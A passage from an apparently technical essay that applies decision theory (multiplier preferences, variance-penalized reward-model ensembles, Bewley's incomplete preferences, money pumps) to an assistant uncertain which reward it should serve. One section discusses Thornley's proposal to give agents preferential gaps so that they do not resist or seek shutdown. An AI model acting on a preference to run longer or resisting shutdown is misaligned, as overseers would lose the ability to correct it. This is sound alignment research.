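| 5 | 2.83 | 2.70 | 4 | 0.12 | D |
| 10 | 3.80 | 3.52 | 4 | 0.27 | D |
| 20 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4 | 0.38 | A |
| very large | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.5 | A |

Praise scores higher than the default once θ exceeds about 12.2. At θ = 5, the worst-case weights give praise an average of 1.19, and the penalty for departing from equal weights adds 1.64, for a total of 2.83. The default scores 4 at every θ because it is worth 4 under both candidates, so changing the weights cannot lower its average.

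Each candidate also puts a ceiling on a policy's score. Moving all the weight to candidate i incurs a penalty of θ log(1/q_i), so the score can't exceed V_i + θ log(1/q_i). With θ = 5, a candidate with a reference weight of 0.01 sets a ceiling 23 points above the policy's value under it. An unlikely candidate can therefore rule out a policy whose value under it is very low, but a very high value under it barely raises the score. If the designer adds a candidate with weight 0.01 and splits the rest equally between approval and benefit, the score of praise depends on its value under the new candidate. A value of 1,000 raises the score only from 2.83 to 2.88, while a value of −1,000 lowers it to about −977.

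### What the axioms imply for candidate rewards

Under the weaker axiom, the agent's caution can depend on the stakes. At θ = 5 the agent prefers the default to praise. Suppose each option has one chance in four of taking effect, and otherwise the outcome is worth 0 under both rewards. Praise is then worth (2.5, 0) and the default (1, 1). Praise scores 1.10 and the default scores 1, so the agent switches to praise. Certainty independence would rule out this switch. If the alternative outcome were worth 8 instead of 0, every value would rise by 6 and the agent would still prefer praise, as the weaker axiom requires.

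It seems sensible for an assistant to take small gambles on the true reward and decline large ones, but the designer has to know what counts as large. Strzalecki (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, proved that multiplying every utility by some number leaves the agent's preferences unchanged only if θ is multiplied by the same number. Engineers who rescale all the rewards to stabilize training but leave θ alone will change how cautious the agent is.

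Strzalecki's main result, which he published in final form in 2011, identifies the axioms behind the exponential formula. Maccheroni and his co-authors had doubted that any meaningful axioms could single it out, and regarded it as a mathematical convenience. Strzalecki showed that a variational agent has multiplier preferences exactly when it also satisfies three of Savage's postulates:

- P2, the sure-thing principle.
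- P4, under which the agent's choice of which event to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
- P6, which requires that one can divide the states into events so unlikely that changing an act's outcome in any one of them does not reverse a strict preference.

Ranking policies by −θ log Z is the same as ranking them by the average of −exp(−V_i/θ) under the reference weights. This is the smooth rule with an exponential φ and one distribution for each candidate, so it obeys the sure-thing principle across candidates, even though ambiguity-averse agents are known for violating it.

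The agent's ambiguity aversion appears only when it compares unknown odds with known ones. In one of Strzalecki's examples, one person has utility x for an amount x and sets θ = 1, while another has utility −exp(−x) and trusts the reference weights completely. If every act has a definite outcome in each state, the two make identical choices, so an observer cannot tell distrust of the weights from ordinary risk aversion. Once lotteries with known odds are available, the first person prefers a bet on Ellsberg's half-red urn to a bet on the urn with unknown contents, while the second is indifferent. Neither would make the usual choices from the 90-ball urn if the three colours are the states, because those choices violate the sure-thing principle.

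Strzalecki's theorem, like Savage's, assumes finely divisible states, so it doesn't cover a list of two candidates on its own. A designer with such a list can still use the formula, but has to defend it by its results.

### The same formula for learned reward models

The formula also appears in work on language-model training. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (June 2026), discussed earlier, gives one Bayesian derivation in which uncertainty makes an output more attractive and another derivation in which uncertainty makes it less attractive. In the second, an imaginary opponent chooses the distribution of an output's reward r, subject to a penalty of β times the divergence from the distribution the developer believes. The effective reward is then −β log E[exp(−r/β)], which is the multiplier formula with β in place of θ.

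Developers often train several reward models and combine their scores, and the paper uses the formula to relate three common ways of doing so. As β becomes very large, the formula approaches the mean of the scores. As β approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. The third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, and it comes from expanding the formula as a series:

mean − variance/(2β) + further terms.

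If the rewards follow a normal distribution, the further terms are zero and the variance penalty is exact. For any other distribution, it is an approximation, most accurate when β is large. With β = 20, praise has an approximate value of 4.375 and an exact value of 4.381. With β = 5, these values are 2.5 and 2.83.

With β = 2 the approximation fails. Praise has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so the penalized score is 5 − 25/4 = −1.25, below the worst case of 0, whereas the exact formula gives 1.37. The paper warns of this problem with a simulated group of ten reward models, eight of which score a suspect response highly while two flag it. When β is small, the penalized score falls below the lowest score in the group, so no weighted average of the ten scores could equal it.

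A different cost function shows what has gone wrong. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2004) list mean-variance preferences, which economists use to model investors, as another special case of variational preferences. The mean minus variance/(2θ) results from making the cost θ/2 times the average squared gap between p_i/q_i and 1, where the average uses the reference weights. The worst-case weight on candidate i is then

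q_i · (1 − (V_i − mean)/θ).

For praise at θ = 2, this gives approval a weight of −0.75 and benefit a weight of 1.75. Weights cannot be negative, and if we enforce this with the same penalty on departures, praise scores 1. Without this constraint, the rule can also violate monotonicity. A useless reply worth 0 under both rewards has no variance and scores 0, so at θ = 2 it ranks above praise, even though praise is better under approval and no worse under benefit.

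Despite the warning, the paper recommends the variance penalty as the default for small groups of reward models, because the further terms are hard to estimate when the models are a small sample from a wider distribution of possible rewards. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71% with five models. The paper estimates variance by dividing by one less than the number of models, which doubles the variance when there are two models and would give praise a score of −7.5 at β = 2. A designer whose candidates are a complete list with chosen weights doesn't need to estimate anything and can use the exact formula.

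The paper uses the same β to control how strongly training keeps the language model close to its starting behaviour, though it calls this a simplification and allows for separate values. With a single β, a developer who gives the model more freedom to change also makes it more pessimistic about rewards. That may be reasonable, because reward models are least reliable on unfamiliar outputs, but the size of the added pessimism has no independent justification.

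Scoring each output separately adds pessimism here, as it does for the pure minimum. In the earlier example of two answers worth (6, 2) and (2, 6), applying the formula with β = 1 to each answer separately gives the pair a total of 5.35, less than the 6 for two bland answers. Applying it to the whole policy gives the pair 8.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* shows mathematically what each method assumes about the reward distribution. It reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence that any of the methods makes a trained model behave better.

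### When the list of models omits the truth

Hansen and Sargent's original worry was that the reference model might be wrong. An agent may have several models and suspect that all of them are. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give the example of a policymaker with several climate models, each a deliberate simplification. Their agent has a set Q of such models and values an act at

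min_p { EU_p(f) + min_{q∈Q} c(p, q) },

where c(p, q) measures the distance between p and q. A distribution outside Q costs as much as its distance from the nearest model in Q. With the Kullback-Leibler cost, this means calculating the multiplier score from each model in turn and taking the lowest. If the models for the assistant are the weights on approval from 0.3 to 0.7 and θ is 20, praise is worth 2.51, whereas maxmin over the same weights gives 3. The difference is the allowance for the possibility that none of these weights is right.

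Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show that an agent satisfying full certainty independence would have to behave as if misspecification were no concern and apply maxmin to Q. An agent that is cautious about the whole list of models must let the size of the stakes affect its choices, which the weaker independence axiom allows.

This allowance does not cover a missing candidate reward. Climate models are distributions over states that the policymaker can describe, so a missing model is another distribution over the same states, whereas a missing reward is a missing state. The divergences in this theory are infinite for any distribution that gives weight to something the model rules out, so no finite θ lets the agent consider a reward it has not listed. Suppose the true reward is unlisted and also counts the interests of the lenders who will finance the flawed plan. The default is worth −20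 under that reward because vague guidance lets the plan go ahead, but it still scores 4 at every θ.

A designer could add a catch-all "something else" candidate and guess how bad each option might be under it. If this candidate has a weight of 0.02, approval and benefit share the rest, and the designer guesses that praise is worth −20 under the catch-all, adding it lowers an averaging agent's score for praise only from 5 to 4.5, but lowers the score of a multiplier agent with θ = 5 from 2.83 to −2.5. If the guess were −40, the multiplier score would be −20.5. The catch-all gives the agent a reason to distrust unfamiliar actions, but the result then depends mostly on the designer's guess.

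In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) makes the agent more cautious when its models have fit past data poorly. He sets 1/θ proportional to the average log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much worse, per observation, the agent's best model fits the past than the best model in a much wider class. The agent calculates a multiplier score from each of its models and averages the scores, weighting them by the models' probabilities. It therefore distrusts each model's predictions but is ambiguity-neutral about which model is best. Hansen and Miao (2018), in *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments*, likewise separate doubt about the weights on the models from doubt about what each model predicts.

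One of Lanzani's examples shows why an ordinary Bayesian might want this protection. A gambler can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out, and each bet wins or loses 1. She believes the chance of heads is either 0.9 or 0.4, but it is 0.6. The observed tosses fit 0.4 better, so she ends up betting on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average, when she could have lost nothing by staying out. Under Lanzani's rule, θ settles at c/0.081, where c is a constant that sets the agent's tolerance for poor fit. The multiplier formula, applied to the bet on tails, makes her stay out if θ is below about 2.5, so any c below 0.2 protects her.

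Lanzani proves a more general result for problems in which one model fits best whatever the agent does, and in which the models' predictions for different actions are suitably connected. For each such problem, some value of c gives the agent a long-run payoff that is close to its guaranteed payoff or better, and close to the best attainable if one of its models is correct. If the concern grows much faster or much slower than the average misfit, the agent falls short of one of these standards in some problems. When the agent is misspecified and its behaviour settles down, too little concern leads it to maximize expected utility under its best-fitting models, and too much leads to a very pessimistic form of maxmin. Under the proportional rule, the agent may alternate between cautious and bold actions, because its models can predict the results of cautious actions well, which leads it to trust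 them again.

If this rule were applied to the training data, the assistant would stop being cautious just when it needs to be. The candidate rewards fit those data perfectly, so the measured misfit is zero, θ becomes infinite, and the assistant averages over the candidates. With equal weights, it then praises the flawed plan. The training data could not have revealed an error in the weights or a missing candidate that agrees with the others on familiar requests. The rule would be more useful after deployment, if users kept reacting in ways that none of the candidates predicted.

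### Choosing θ and the reference weights

The reference weights have the same problems as an averaging agent's weights, including that they depend on how the designer counts the candidates. If the designer splits benefit into two candidates and gives each of the three resulting candidates a weight of 1/3, the score for criticism at θ = 5 rises from 2.70 to 4.06, just above the default.

Errors in the weights matter less as θ falls. At θ = 5 the agent chooses the default for any reference weight on approval between about 0.34 and 0.64, and at θ = 2 for any weight between about 0.13 and 0.87. A team whose members' estimates range from 0.2 to 0.8 could therefore set θ to 2 and make this decision without agreeing on a weight. This is a practical reason for a low θ, although the same value may be too cautious or too bold in a decision with different stakes. A designer also can't simply choose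 the lowest θ to be safe, because as θ approaches zero, the reference weights stop mattering and the agent follows the pure worst-case rule. Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that allowing too many ways for a model to be wrong may leave little of value to say about the decision.

Strzalecki suggests measuring θ by asking what sure amount a person would accept in place of a bet with known odds, and what sure amount in place of a similar bet with unknown odds. The larger the gap, the lower θ is. A designer who values a fair coin toss between 10 and 0 at a sure 5, but would exchange praise for a sure 2.83, is using θ = 5. People can then discuss θ as a judgement about how cautious they want the system to be, though this method doesn't show whether that much caution is justified.

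Economists also tie θ to evidence with a heuristic called the *detection error probability*, which is how often a statistician with the available data would confuse the reference distribution with the worst-case one. Guarding against the worst case is reasonable if confusion is common, but if it is rare, the difference would already have shown up in the data, and θ is too low. Suppose the weights describe the share of users who want approval, and ten users have stated their preference. At θ = 5, the worst-case share for praising the plan is 0.12 instead of 0.5, and a statistician would confuse the two distributions about 8% of the time. At θ = 20, the share is 0.38 and the error rate is about 34%. A designer who wanted errors to be fairly common would choose a θ closer to 20, at which the assistant praises the plan.

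The method gives no guidance when there is one true reward and the data are equally likely under any weights. The statistician can then only guess, and is wrong half the time at every θ.

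## The case for leaving preferences incomplete

Averaging, maxmin and the rules between them all rank praise and criticism, although the candidate rewards rank them in opposite orders and nothing in the training data favours either candidate. An agent could instead have no preference between praise and criticism, which is different from finding them equally good. Suppose a warmer tone raised the value of praise from (10, 0) to (11, 0). An agent that had found the two equally good would now prefer praise. An agent with no preference might still have none, because criticism, worth (0, 9), is still better if benefit is the true reward. Sami Petersen calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap* in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023).

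### Unanimity and inertia

Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, kept most of the assumptions behind expected utility but dropped completeness, the requirement that the agent can rank any two acts. He proved that such an agent has a set C of probability distributions and prefers f to g exactly when

EU_p(f) > EU_p(g) for every p in C.

Under the *unanimity rule*, the agent prefers one act to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in a set C. The proof that preferences take this form starts from the independence axiom, which implies that the agent's preference between two acts depends only on the difference between their utilities in each state. A difference is acceptable if the agent prefers it to no change. The sum of two acceptable differences is also acceptable, as is any positive multiple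 of one, so the acceptable differences form a convex cone. By a separation theorem, this cone consists of all the differences whose average is positive under every distribution in some set, and that set is C.

In the assistant's case, moving from the default (D) to praise (A) changes the values by (6, −4), and moving from the default to criticism (B) changes them by (−4, 5). Each move is a gain under one reward and a loss under the other. The agent has no preference among the three options if every weighting is allowed, or if the weight on approval runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If the weight runs only from 0.45 to 0.55, the agent prefers both praise and criticism to the default but still can't rank them against each other.

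As Hill points out, maxmin keeps the complete ranking and weakens the sure-thing principle, while the unanimity rule keeps the sure-thing principle and gives up the complete ranking. Under the unanimity rule, any value that two policies share cancels when we subtract one policy's value from the other's, so it can't affect the comparison. But the rule doesn't explain the common choices from Ellsberg's urns, because it leaves the bets unranked. Bewley accepted that Ellsberg's experiments neither confirm nor contradict his theory.

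Unanimity alone doesn't determine how the assistant should answer the user. Bewley therefore added an *inertia* assumption, under which the agent leaves its status quo only for something it prefers. If the status quo is the default answer, the assistant gives that answer, since neither praise nor criticism is better than it under both rewards.

Inertia also explains why an agent's choices need not reveal a complete ranking, even though it must always choose something. Consider a ticket worth 1 if approval is the true reward and nothing otherwise. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, an agent with inertia will buy the ticket only for less than 0.3 and sell it only for more than 0.7. An agent with a single weight would switch from buying to selling at one price. The gap between the two prices is observable, so incomplete preferences are testable when combined with inertia.

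Bewley argued that inertia is compatible with rationality, meaning doing one's best to serve one's own interests and values where these determine a choice. He did not claim that rationality requires inertia, and an agent that moved at random between unranked options would break none of his other axioms.

### A set of reward functions in place of a set of weights

Bewley's agent has one utility function and is unsure about the state of the world. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved the corresponding theorem for an agent that, like the one in Maccheroni's maxmin theory, knows the odds but not how to value the outcomes. If its preferences are transitive and satisfy independence and a fairly mild continuity condition, there is a set U of utility functions such that

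p ≿ q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U.

If the members of U are the candidate rewards, one policy is at least as good as another exactly when its value V_i is at least as high for every candidate i. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that doubts about completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they never published the details.

The theorem requires the set of outcomes to be compact, which any finite set is. Leonetti (2025) has since shown that, for lotteries with finitely many outcomes, a similar result holds when the whole set of outcomes is countable and fails when it is uncountable. This limit would not affect an assistant whose outcomes are the replies it could write, because there are only countably many finite strings of text.

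Preferences determine the set U less tightly than they determine a single utility function. Every comparison stays the same if we multiply a member of U by a positive number, add a constant to it, or add weighted sums of the members to the set. Dubra and colleagues proved that two sets represent the same preferences only if these operations generate the same collection of functions from both.

This makes the unanimity rule attractive for candidate rewards. Doubling every benefit figure changed the choice of the averaging agent and of the maxmin agent with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, but it can't change whether one option scores higher than another under both candidates. Splitting benefit into two kinds with the same values can't change that either. Adding a candidate under which praise is worth 1,000 can't make the agent prefer praise, because praise would still have to score higher under approval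 and benefit. These advantages depend on requiring unanimity across the candidates themselves. A designer who narrows the weights to between 0.3 and 0.7 has to decide again how points of approval compare with points of benefit, and how to count the candidates.

### Whether the default is a permissible choice

An agent with incomplete preferences can also use rules other than inertia to choose. The statistician Peter Walley allowed an agent to choose any *maximal* option, meaning one that no single available option beats under every admissible weighting. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule, introduced in 1974, allows only *E-admissible* options, meaning those that are best among the available options under at least one admissible weighting. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues point out in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that both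 rules reduce to expected utility when there is only one weighting.

The default is maximal, since neither praise nor criticism beats it under both rewards. It is not E-admissible, because no weighting of the two rewards makes it the best option, which is also why the averaging agent never chose it. Praise is best when the weight on approval is at least 9/19, and criticism is best when it is at most 9/19. Even at 9/19, where praise and criticism are each worth about 4.74, the default is worth only 4. Changing the units of benefit would move the point where praise overtakes criticism, but the default would still not be best under any weighting.

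| Rule, with every weighting allowed | Permissible choices |
|---|---|
| E-admissibility | A or B |
| Maximality | A, B or D |
| Unanimity with inertia, D as status quo | D |
| Maxmin | D |

A designer who leaves preferences incomplete to make an assistant cautious therefore has to check the choice rule carefully. Maximality permits the default answer but doesn't require it, and E-admissibility forbids it. Only inertia makes the agent keep the default, and only if the agent can't randomize between praise and criticism. Bewley allows random plans, and some lotteries over praise and criticism have a higher expected value than the default under both rewards.

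Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, defends the stricter rule with a similar problem. One gamble gains $55 if a hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, another has the payoffs reversed, and refusing both gains and loses nothing. Refusing is never best, because at least one gamble has a positive expected value whatever the probability of the hypothesis. If each gamble instead gains $45 or loses $55, refusing is best when the probability is near one half. Under maximality, all three choices are permissible in both cases. Levi considers this a mistake, because maximality uses expected utilities only to compare options in pairs. He likens choosing an option that no permissible probability supports to believing a proposition one has already ruled out.

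The assistant's default would become E-admissible if it were worth 5 under both rewards, since it would then be the best option when the weight on approval is between about 0.44 and 0.5. Maximality permits the default whether it is worth 4 or 5. If every weighting is allowed, it permits even a default worth 0.1 under both rewards, because praise is worth 0 if benefit is the true reward and criticism is worth 0 if approval is. An agent with inertia would keep giving that nearly useless answer.

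Despite Levi's argument, there is still a case for choosing a default worth 4. The agent knows that one of the other options is better, but doesn't know which. The default falls short of the best attainable value by 6 under approval or 5 under benefit, while praise can fall short by 9 and criticism by 10. Choosing the default is a reasonable way to limit these losses, but it relies on a common scale for the two rewards, which unanimity did not require.

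Whether the default is E-admissible also depends on the other options. It is E-admissible if the only alternative is praise or the only alternative is criticism, but not if both are available. Levi doesn't regard this as irrational, because an agent with indeterminate weights can choose an option without judging it the best. It is awkward for a designer, though, because after a second bold option is added, the agent would no longer be permitted to choose the cautious default.

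Walley thought the disagreement over maximality and E-admissibility would mostly disappear if agents could choose mixtures of their options, because the two rules then allow the same options. Levi replied that in real decisions agents can rarely choose every mixture.

### How caution completes the ranking

Someone who accepts the unanimity rule can still want a definite choice in every case. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, gave the agent two rankings. A choice is *objectively rational* if the agent can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. The objective ranking is incomplete and follows the unanimity rule. The subjective ranking is complete and satisfies the maxmin axioms other than uncertainty aversion. Two conditions connect the rankings:

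- *Consistency*: if f is objectively at least as good as g, it is also subjectively at least as good.
- *Caution*: if an act g is not objectively at least as good as a constant act f, then f is subjectively at least as good as g.

Together these conditions make the subjective ranking maxmin over the same set C that the unanimity rule uses. For the assistant with weights from 0.3 to 0.7, praise is worth at least 3 under every weighting in the set, so by consistency the agent ranks it at least as high as a sure 3. Under some weightings praise is worth less than 3.1, so by caution the agent ranks a sure 3.1 at least as high as praise. The same argument applies to any sure amount above 3, so by continuity the agent ranks praise equal to a sure 3, which is its lowest value over the set. Uncertainty aversion follows from the caution condition, so the theorem doesn't assume it separately.

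A slightly stronger condition is that the agent strictly prefers a constant act to any act that is not objectively at least as good. With this condition, the subjective ranking only has to be complete, transitive, continuous and consistent with the objective one for maxmin to follow.

Gilboa and colleagues admit that caution is a demanding condition, and that it makes maxmin extreme if the set contains every distribution the evidence allows. Without caution, consistency requires only that the weightings behind the agent's choices belong to the set behind its objective ranking. The agent could use a narrower set, or a single weighting, in which case it averages. Averaging with equal weights and maxmin over every weighting both respect all the unanimous comparisons in the assistant example, so respecting unanimity doesn't determine which of the two rules to use.

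The theorem also assumes that the agent can rank all constant acts objectively, so it can be uncertain about the facts but not about its tastes. Treating V_i as the outcome meets this condition, but we then need a common scale to identify the constant acts, as we did for maxmin. If we start from the set of utility functions in Dubra and colleagues' theorem, the condition fails because the agent may be unable to rank even two perfectly predictable replies.

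### When the status quo is the wrong one

With inertia, the status quo largely determines what the agent does. If the assistant already planned to praise the user, it would keep praising, because criticism and the default both score worse on approval. If it already planned to criticize, it would keep criticizing. The same candidates and options can therefore lead to any of the three answers.

A maxmin agent doesn't have this problem. With weights from 0.3 to 0.7, it moves to the default wherever it starts. Bewley describes the same contrast in insurance, where people with maxmin preferences are very likely to insure against an ambiguous loss, while people with incomplete preferences and inertia may keep the risk they already have because buying insurance is worse under some of their probabilities. He considered this an advantage of his theory, since it might explain why many insurance markets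 don't exist. In an AI system, it would mean that a risky habit from training could persist simply because nothing else was better under every candidate.

A defender of inertia can reply that the designer should choose the status quo deliberately. General guidance is a sensible choice for the assistant because it is familiar from training, where it scored positively under both candidates. But the designer can't get such an answer from any rule for incomplete preferences. Some situations may not have one, and even saying nothing isn't neutral if the user is about to sign a loan.

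Bewley offers three accounts of where a status quo comes from. In the first, options appear by complete surprise, and the status quo is whatever the agent had already planned. In the second, the agent expects new options but uses them only if every plan without them is dominated, meaning worse than some other plan under every distribution. He proved that an undominated plan of this kind exists if each new decision is suitably independent of the rest of the agent's life. In the third, looser account, the agent cannot plan for every contingency, so it makes approximate plans and abandons them only for an improvement.

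He showed that the looser account can leave someone worse off. In his example, someone borrows now and repays out of an income that will be either 3 or 5. They think the probability of the lower income is between 1/6 and 1/3, and insurance against it may or may not be offered later. If they ignore the possible offer when they borrow, one undominated plan is to borrow 2. They will then turn the insurance down, because buying it would be a loss if the lower income had a probability of 1/6. Had they anticipated the offer, they could have planned to borrow slightly more and buy a little insurance if it came. That plan is better under every probability in the range, however unlikely the offer. An assistant makes the same mistake if it knows it will often be able to ask its users questions but plans as though it could not.

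### When there are many candidates

Requiring unanimity becomes more restrictive as the list of candidates grows. Suppose a new action has a 90% chance of beating the status quo under each candidate, independently of the others. The chance that it wins under every candidate is about 35% with ten candidates and about 0.5% with fifty. These figures exaggerate the problem, because real candidates wouldn't be independent. They all fit the same training data and would often agree elsewhere. But a single absurd candidate can still block an action that all the sensible ones support.

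The size of the disagreement makes no difference either. The answer worth 1,000 for approval and 3.9 for benefit lost to the default under the pure worst-case rule, and it also can't displace the default under unanimity. Giving each reward a minimum weight solves the problem, as it did for maxmin, but gives up the independence from scale that made unanimity attractive. A designer could instead discard implausible candidates before applying the rule, but would then have to judge plausibility in situations where the training data provide no evidence.

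Whether paralysis is a serious objection depends on what the agent does when it is stuck. An assistant that falls back on general guidance or passes the question to a person loses some usefulness but stays safe if the fallback is safe. An agent controlling a process that needs constant adjustment may have no such fallback.

### Losing by permitted steps

The best-known argument against incomplete preferences is the *money pump*, a sequence of exchanges that leaves the agent worse off than when it started. Suppose the assistant has weights from 0.3 to 0.7 and no inertia, and has drafted a reply that praises the plan, worth (10, 0). An editing tool offers to replace it with criticism, worth (0, 9). The assistant has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The tool then offers to replace the criticism with fainter praise, worth (7, 0). The assistant again has no preference and may accept.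 The fainter praise is worse than the original under every admissible weighting. Repeating the process with still fainter praise would lower the value further.

The argument shows only that the agent could lose, because its preferences permit each exchange without requiring it. Bewley's inertia blocks the first step because criticism isn't better than praise under every weighting, so the agent keeps its draft. It accepts only exchanges that are improvements under all its weightings, so no series of exchanges can leave it worse off than when it started.

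An agent without inertia can protect itself by remembering the options it has turned down and never choosing anything worse than one of them. After replacing the praise with criticism, it refuses the fainter praise because the original praise was better. An agent that foresees the whole sequence could instead start by choosing a plan that no other available plan beats, and then carry it out. Petersen develops a formal defence of this general kind, based on which prospects the agent is permitted to aim for before it starts choosing.

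Critics object that the agent's choice then depends on options it no longer has. Two assistants with the same preferences, each choosing between criticism and fainter praise, might behave differently only because one had a better draft available earlier. This violates consequentialism, the principle that an agent should ignore branches of a decision that can no longer occur. A defender can answer that the agent has no preference between criticism and fainter praise, so using its history to choose between them never makes it act against its preferences.

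This defence requires the agent to have a reliable memory. An assistant that forgets rejected drafts between sessions, or that shares the work with copies of itself, could still lose this way.

Inertia needs less memory, but it can make the agent miss gains. Suppose two users send flawed plans, the same unknown reward applies to both, and the values of the two replies are added. Giving the default answer twice is worth (8, 8). Praising one plan and criticizing the other is worth (10, 9), which is better under both rewards. An agent that considers the requests together will prefer the second policy. If the requests arrive unexpectedly and one at a time, an agent with inertia gives the default answer to each, because neither departure is an improvement on its own. Soares's Sir Percy similarly refused each of two tickets on a coin but bought them as a pair.

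### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving agents incomplete preferences to keep them from resisting shutdown. An agent has a reason to resist shutdown if it prefers to run for longer, and a reason to seek shutdown if it prefers to stop early. Under his Incomplete Preference Proposal, the agent has preferences only between trajectories in which it runs for the same length of time.

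Indifference between a long run and a short one would not be enough, because any small improvement to the long run would make the agent prefer it and give the agent a reason to influence when it was shut down. If the agent has a preferential gap between the two runs, a small improvement does not make it prefer the long one. Petersen explains that much of the proposal depends on a principle for choice under uncertainty called Timestep Near-Dominance. Roughly, the principle requires that the agent not mind when probability shifts between courses of events with different shutdown times, which in general is possible only if the agent has preferential gaps between them.

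The designer leaves these gaps deliberately, not for lack of evidence about what people want, so the proposal doesn't need a list of candidate rewards. But it must avoid the money pump, and doing so could weaken the protection. Suppose an agent gives up a long, productive run for a short one, and someone then offers it a slightly less productive long run. If its rule is never to choose anything worse than an option it turned down, it must refuse, and so it acts as though it preferred the earlier shutdown, although it has no such preference.

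## Whether different candidate rewards share a scale

Most of the rules so far have treated one point of approval as equal to one point of benefit. Economists who study ambiguity rarely need this assumption, because their agent usually has many probability distributions but only one utility function u. The zero and unit of u are also arbitrary, but replacing u with 2u + 10 doubles every expected utility and adds 10 to it under every distribution, so the lowest is still the lowest and a maxmin agent makes the same choices. Maccheroni's agent, which has a set of utility functions, is an exception.

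Candidate rewards are different utility functions, each with its own zero and unit. Doubling every R2 value, as in the earlier example, switches the averaging agent from praise to criticism. Adding 10 to every R2 value leaves its fit to the training data unchanged but switches the worst-case agent from the default to praise.

| R2 values | A (praise) | B (criticism) | D (default) | Best average, equal weights | Best worst case |
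|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | (10, 0) | (0, 9) | (4, 4) | A | D |
| Plus 10 | (10, 10) | (0, 19) | (4, 14) | A | A |
| Doubled | (10, 0) | (0, 18) | (4, 8) | B | D |

### Units and levels

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's interests into one ranking, has the same problem, because each person has their own utility function. Its results carry over if we replace people with candidate rewards and social alternatives with policies. The economist Amartya Sen worked out which comparisons between people each rule needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes two that matter here:

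- A *level comparison* sets one person's welfare against another's. For the assistant, an example is "praise is worth more if approval is the true reward than criticism is if benefit is": V_1(A) > V_2(B).
- A *unit comparison* sets one person's gain against another's. For the assistant, moving from the default to praise gains 6 under R1, and moving from the default to criticism gains 5 under R2, so the first gain is 1.2 times the second.

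Averaging candidate rewards requires their units to be comparable, but not their zero points. Adding a constant to every R2 value changes every policy's average by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. Doubling R2 affects choices in the same way as doubling its weight, so "equal weights" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units. *The Ignorant Observer* (Gajdos and Kandil, 2006) describes a similar objection by Sen and John Weymark to John Harsanyi's argument for maximizing average utility.

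The worst-case rule needs level comparisons to determine whether V_1(π) or V_2(π) is lower. According to the encyclopedia, it needs nothing else. *Interpersonal level comparability implies comparability of utility differences* disputes this, arguing that under very general conditions anyone who can compare levels can also compare units. This is easy to see for candidate rewards, because only their zero and unit are arbitrary. If the designer knows which benefit scores are as good as approval scores of 0 and 10, she has fixed both. A maxmin agent whose weights run only from 0.3 to 0.7 needs comparable units anyway, since it compares weighted averages.

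The multiplier rule also needs both. In its formula, adding b to every R2 value is equivalent to multiplying R2's reference weight by exp(−b/θ). With θ = 5, adding 10 changes equal weights to about 0.88 on approval and 0.12 on benefit.

A theorem in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) limits which cautious rules can ignore added constants, as averaging does. Suppose a rule ranks all the policies, treats the candidates symmetrically, and ranks one policy above another if it is better under some candidate and worse under none. Suppose also that its ranking of two policies depends only on the values of those two, a condition called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. If adding a separate constant to each candidate never changes the ranking, the rule must be averaging with equal weights. D'Aspremont and Gevers adapted the result from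 John Milnor's work on decisions with unknown probabilities, which includes his axiomatic study *Games Against Nature* (1951).

Even averaging requires comparable units. The encyclopedia gives Sen's extension of a theorem by Kenneth Arrow. With at least three options and no comparisons between scales, any complete and consistent ranking that satisfies independence and respects unanimous preferences must have a dictator, a candidate whose strict preferences always prevail. An agent with a dictator is little better than an ordinary trained agent that pursues one candidate and ignores the rest. The unanimity rule avoids this result by leaving some policies unranked.

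### Why reward models have arbitrary baselines

Reward models for language models have exactly this problem with levels. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way of fitting them. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model assumes that the probability of preferring response y to response y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

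P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))),

where x is the prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the comparisons cannot show whether anyone has done so. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt.

If R1 and R2 are two such models, the rows of the table that add a constant to R2 fit the comparisons as well as the original values do. With 10 added, R2 is at least as high as R1 for all three options. The minimum of the two scores is then always the R1 score, so an agent meant to be cautious about both approval and benefit maximizes only approval.

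The comparisons fix a unit, since a one-point difference always means odds of about 2.7 to 1 that people choose the higher-scoring response. But this unit measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, which may not match how much the choice matters. People may agree almost perfectly about which of two replies is more polite but disagree about which gives better financial advice, even though the advice matters more.

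Standard training methods cancel the arbitrary constant when there is only one reward model. For example, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts their mean reward from each reward, which removes any constant. It then divides by the standard deviation. But if a developer takes the minimum across several models before normalizing, the constants have already affected which model supplies each minimum.

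### Ways of putting the candidates on one scale

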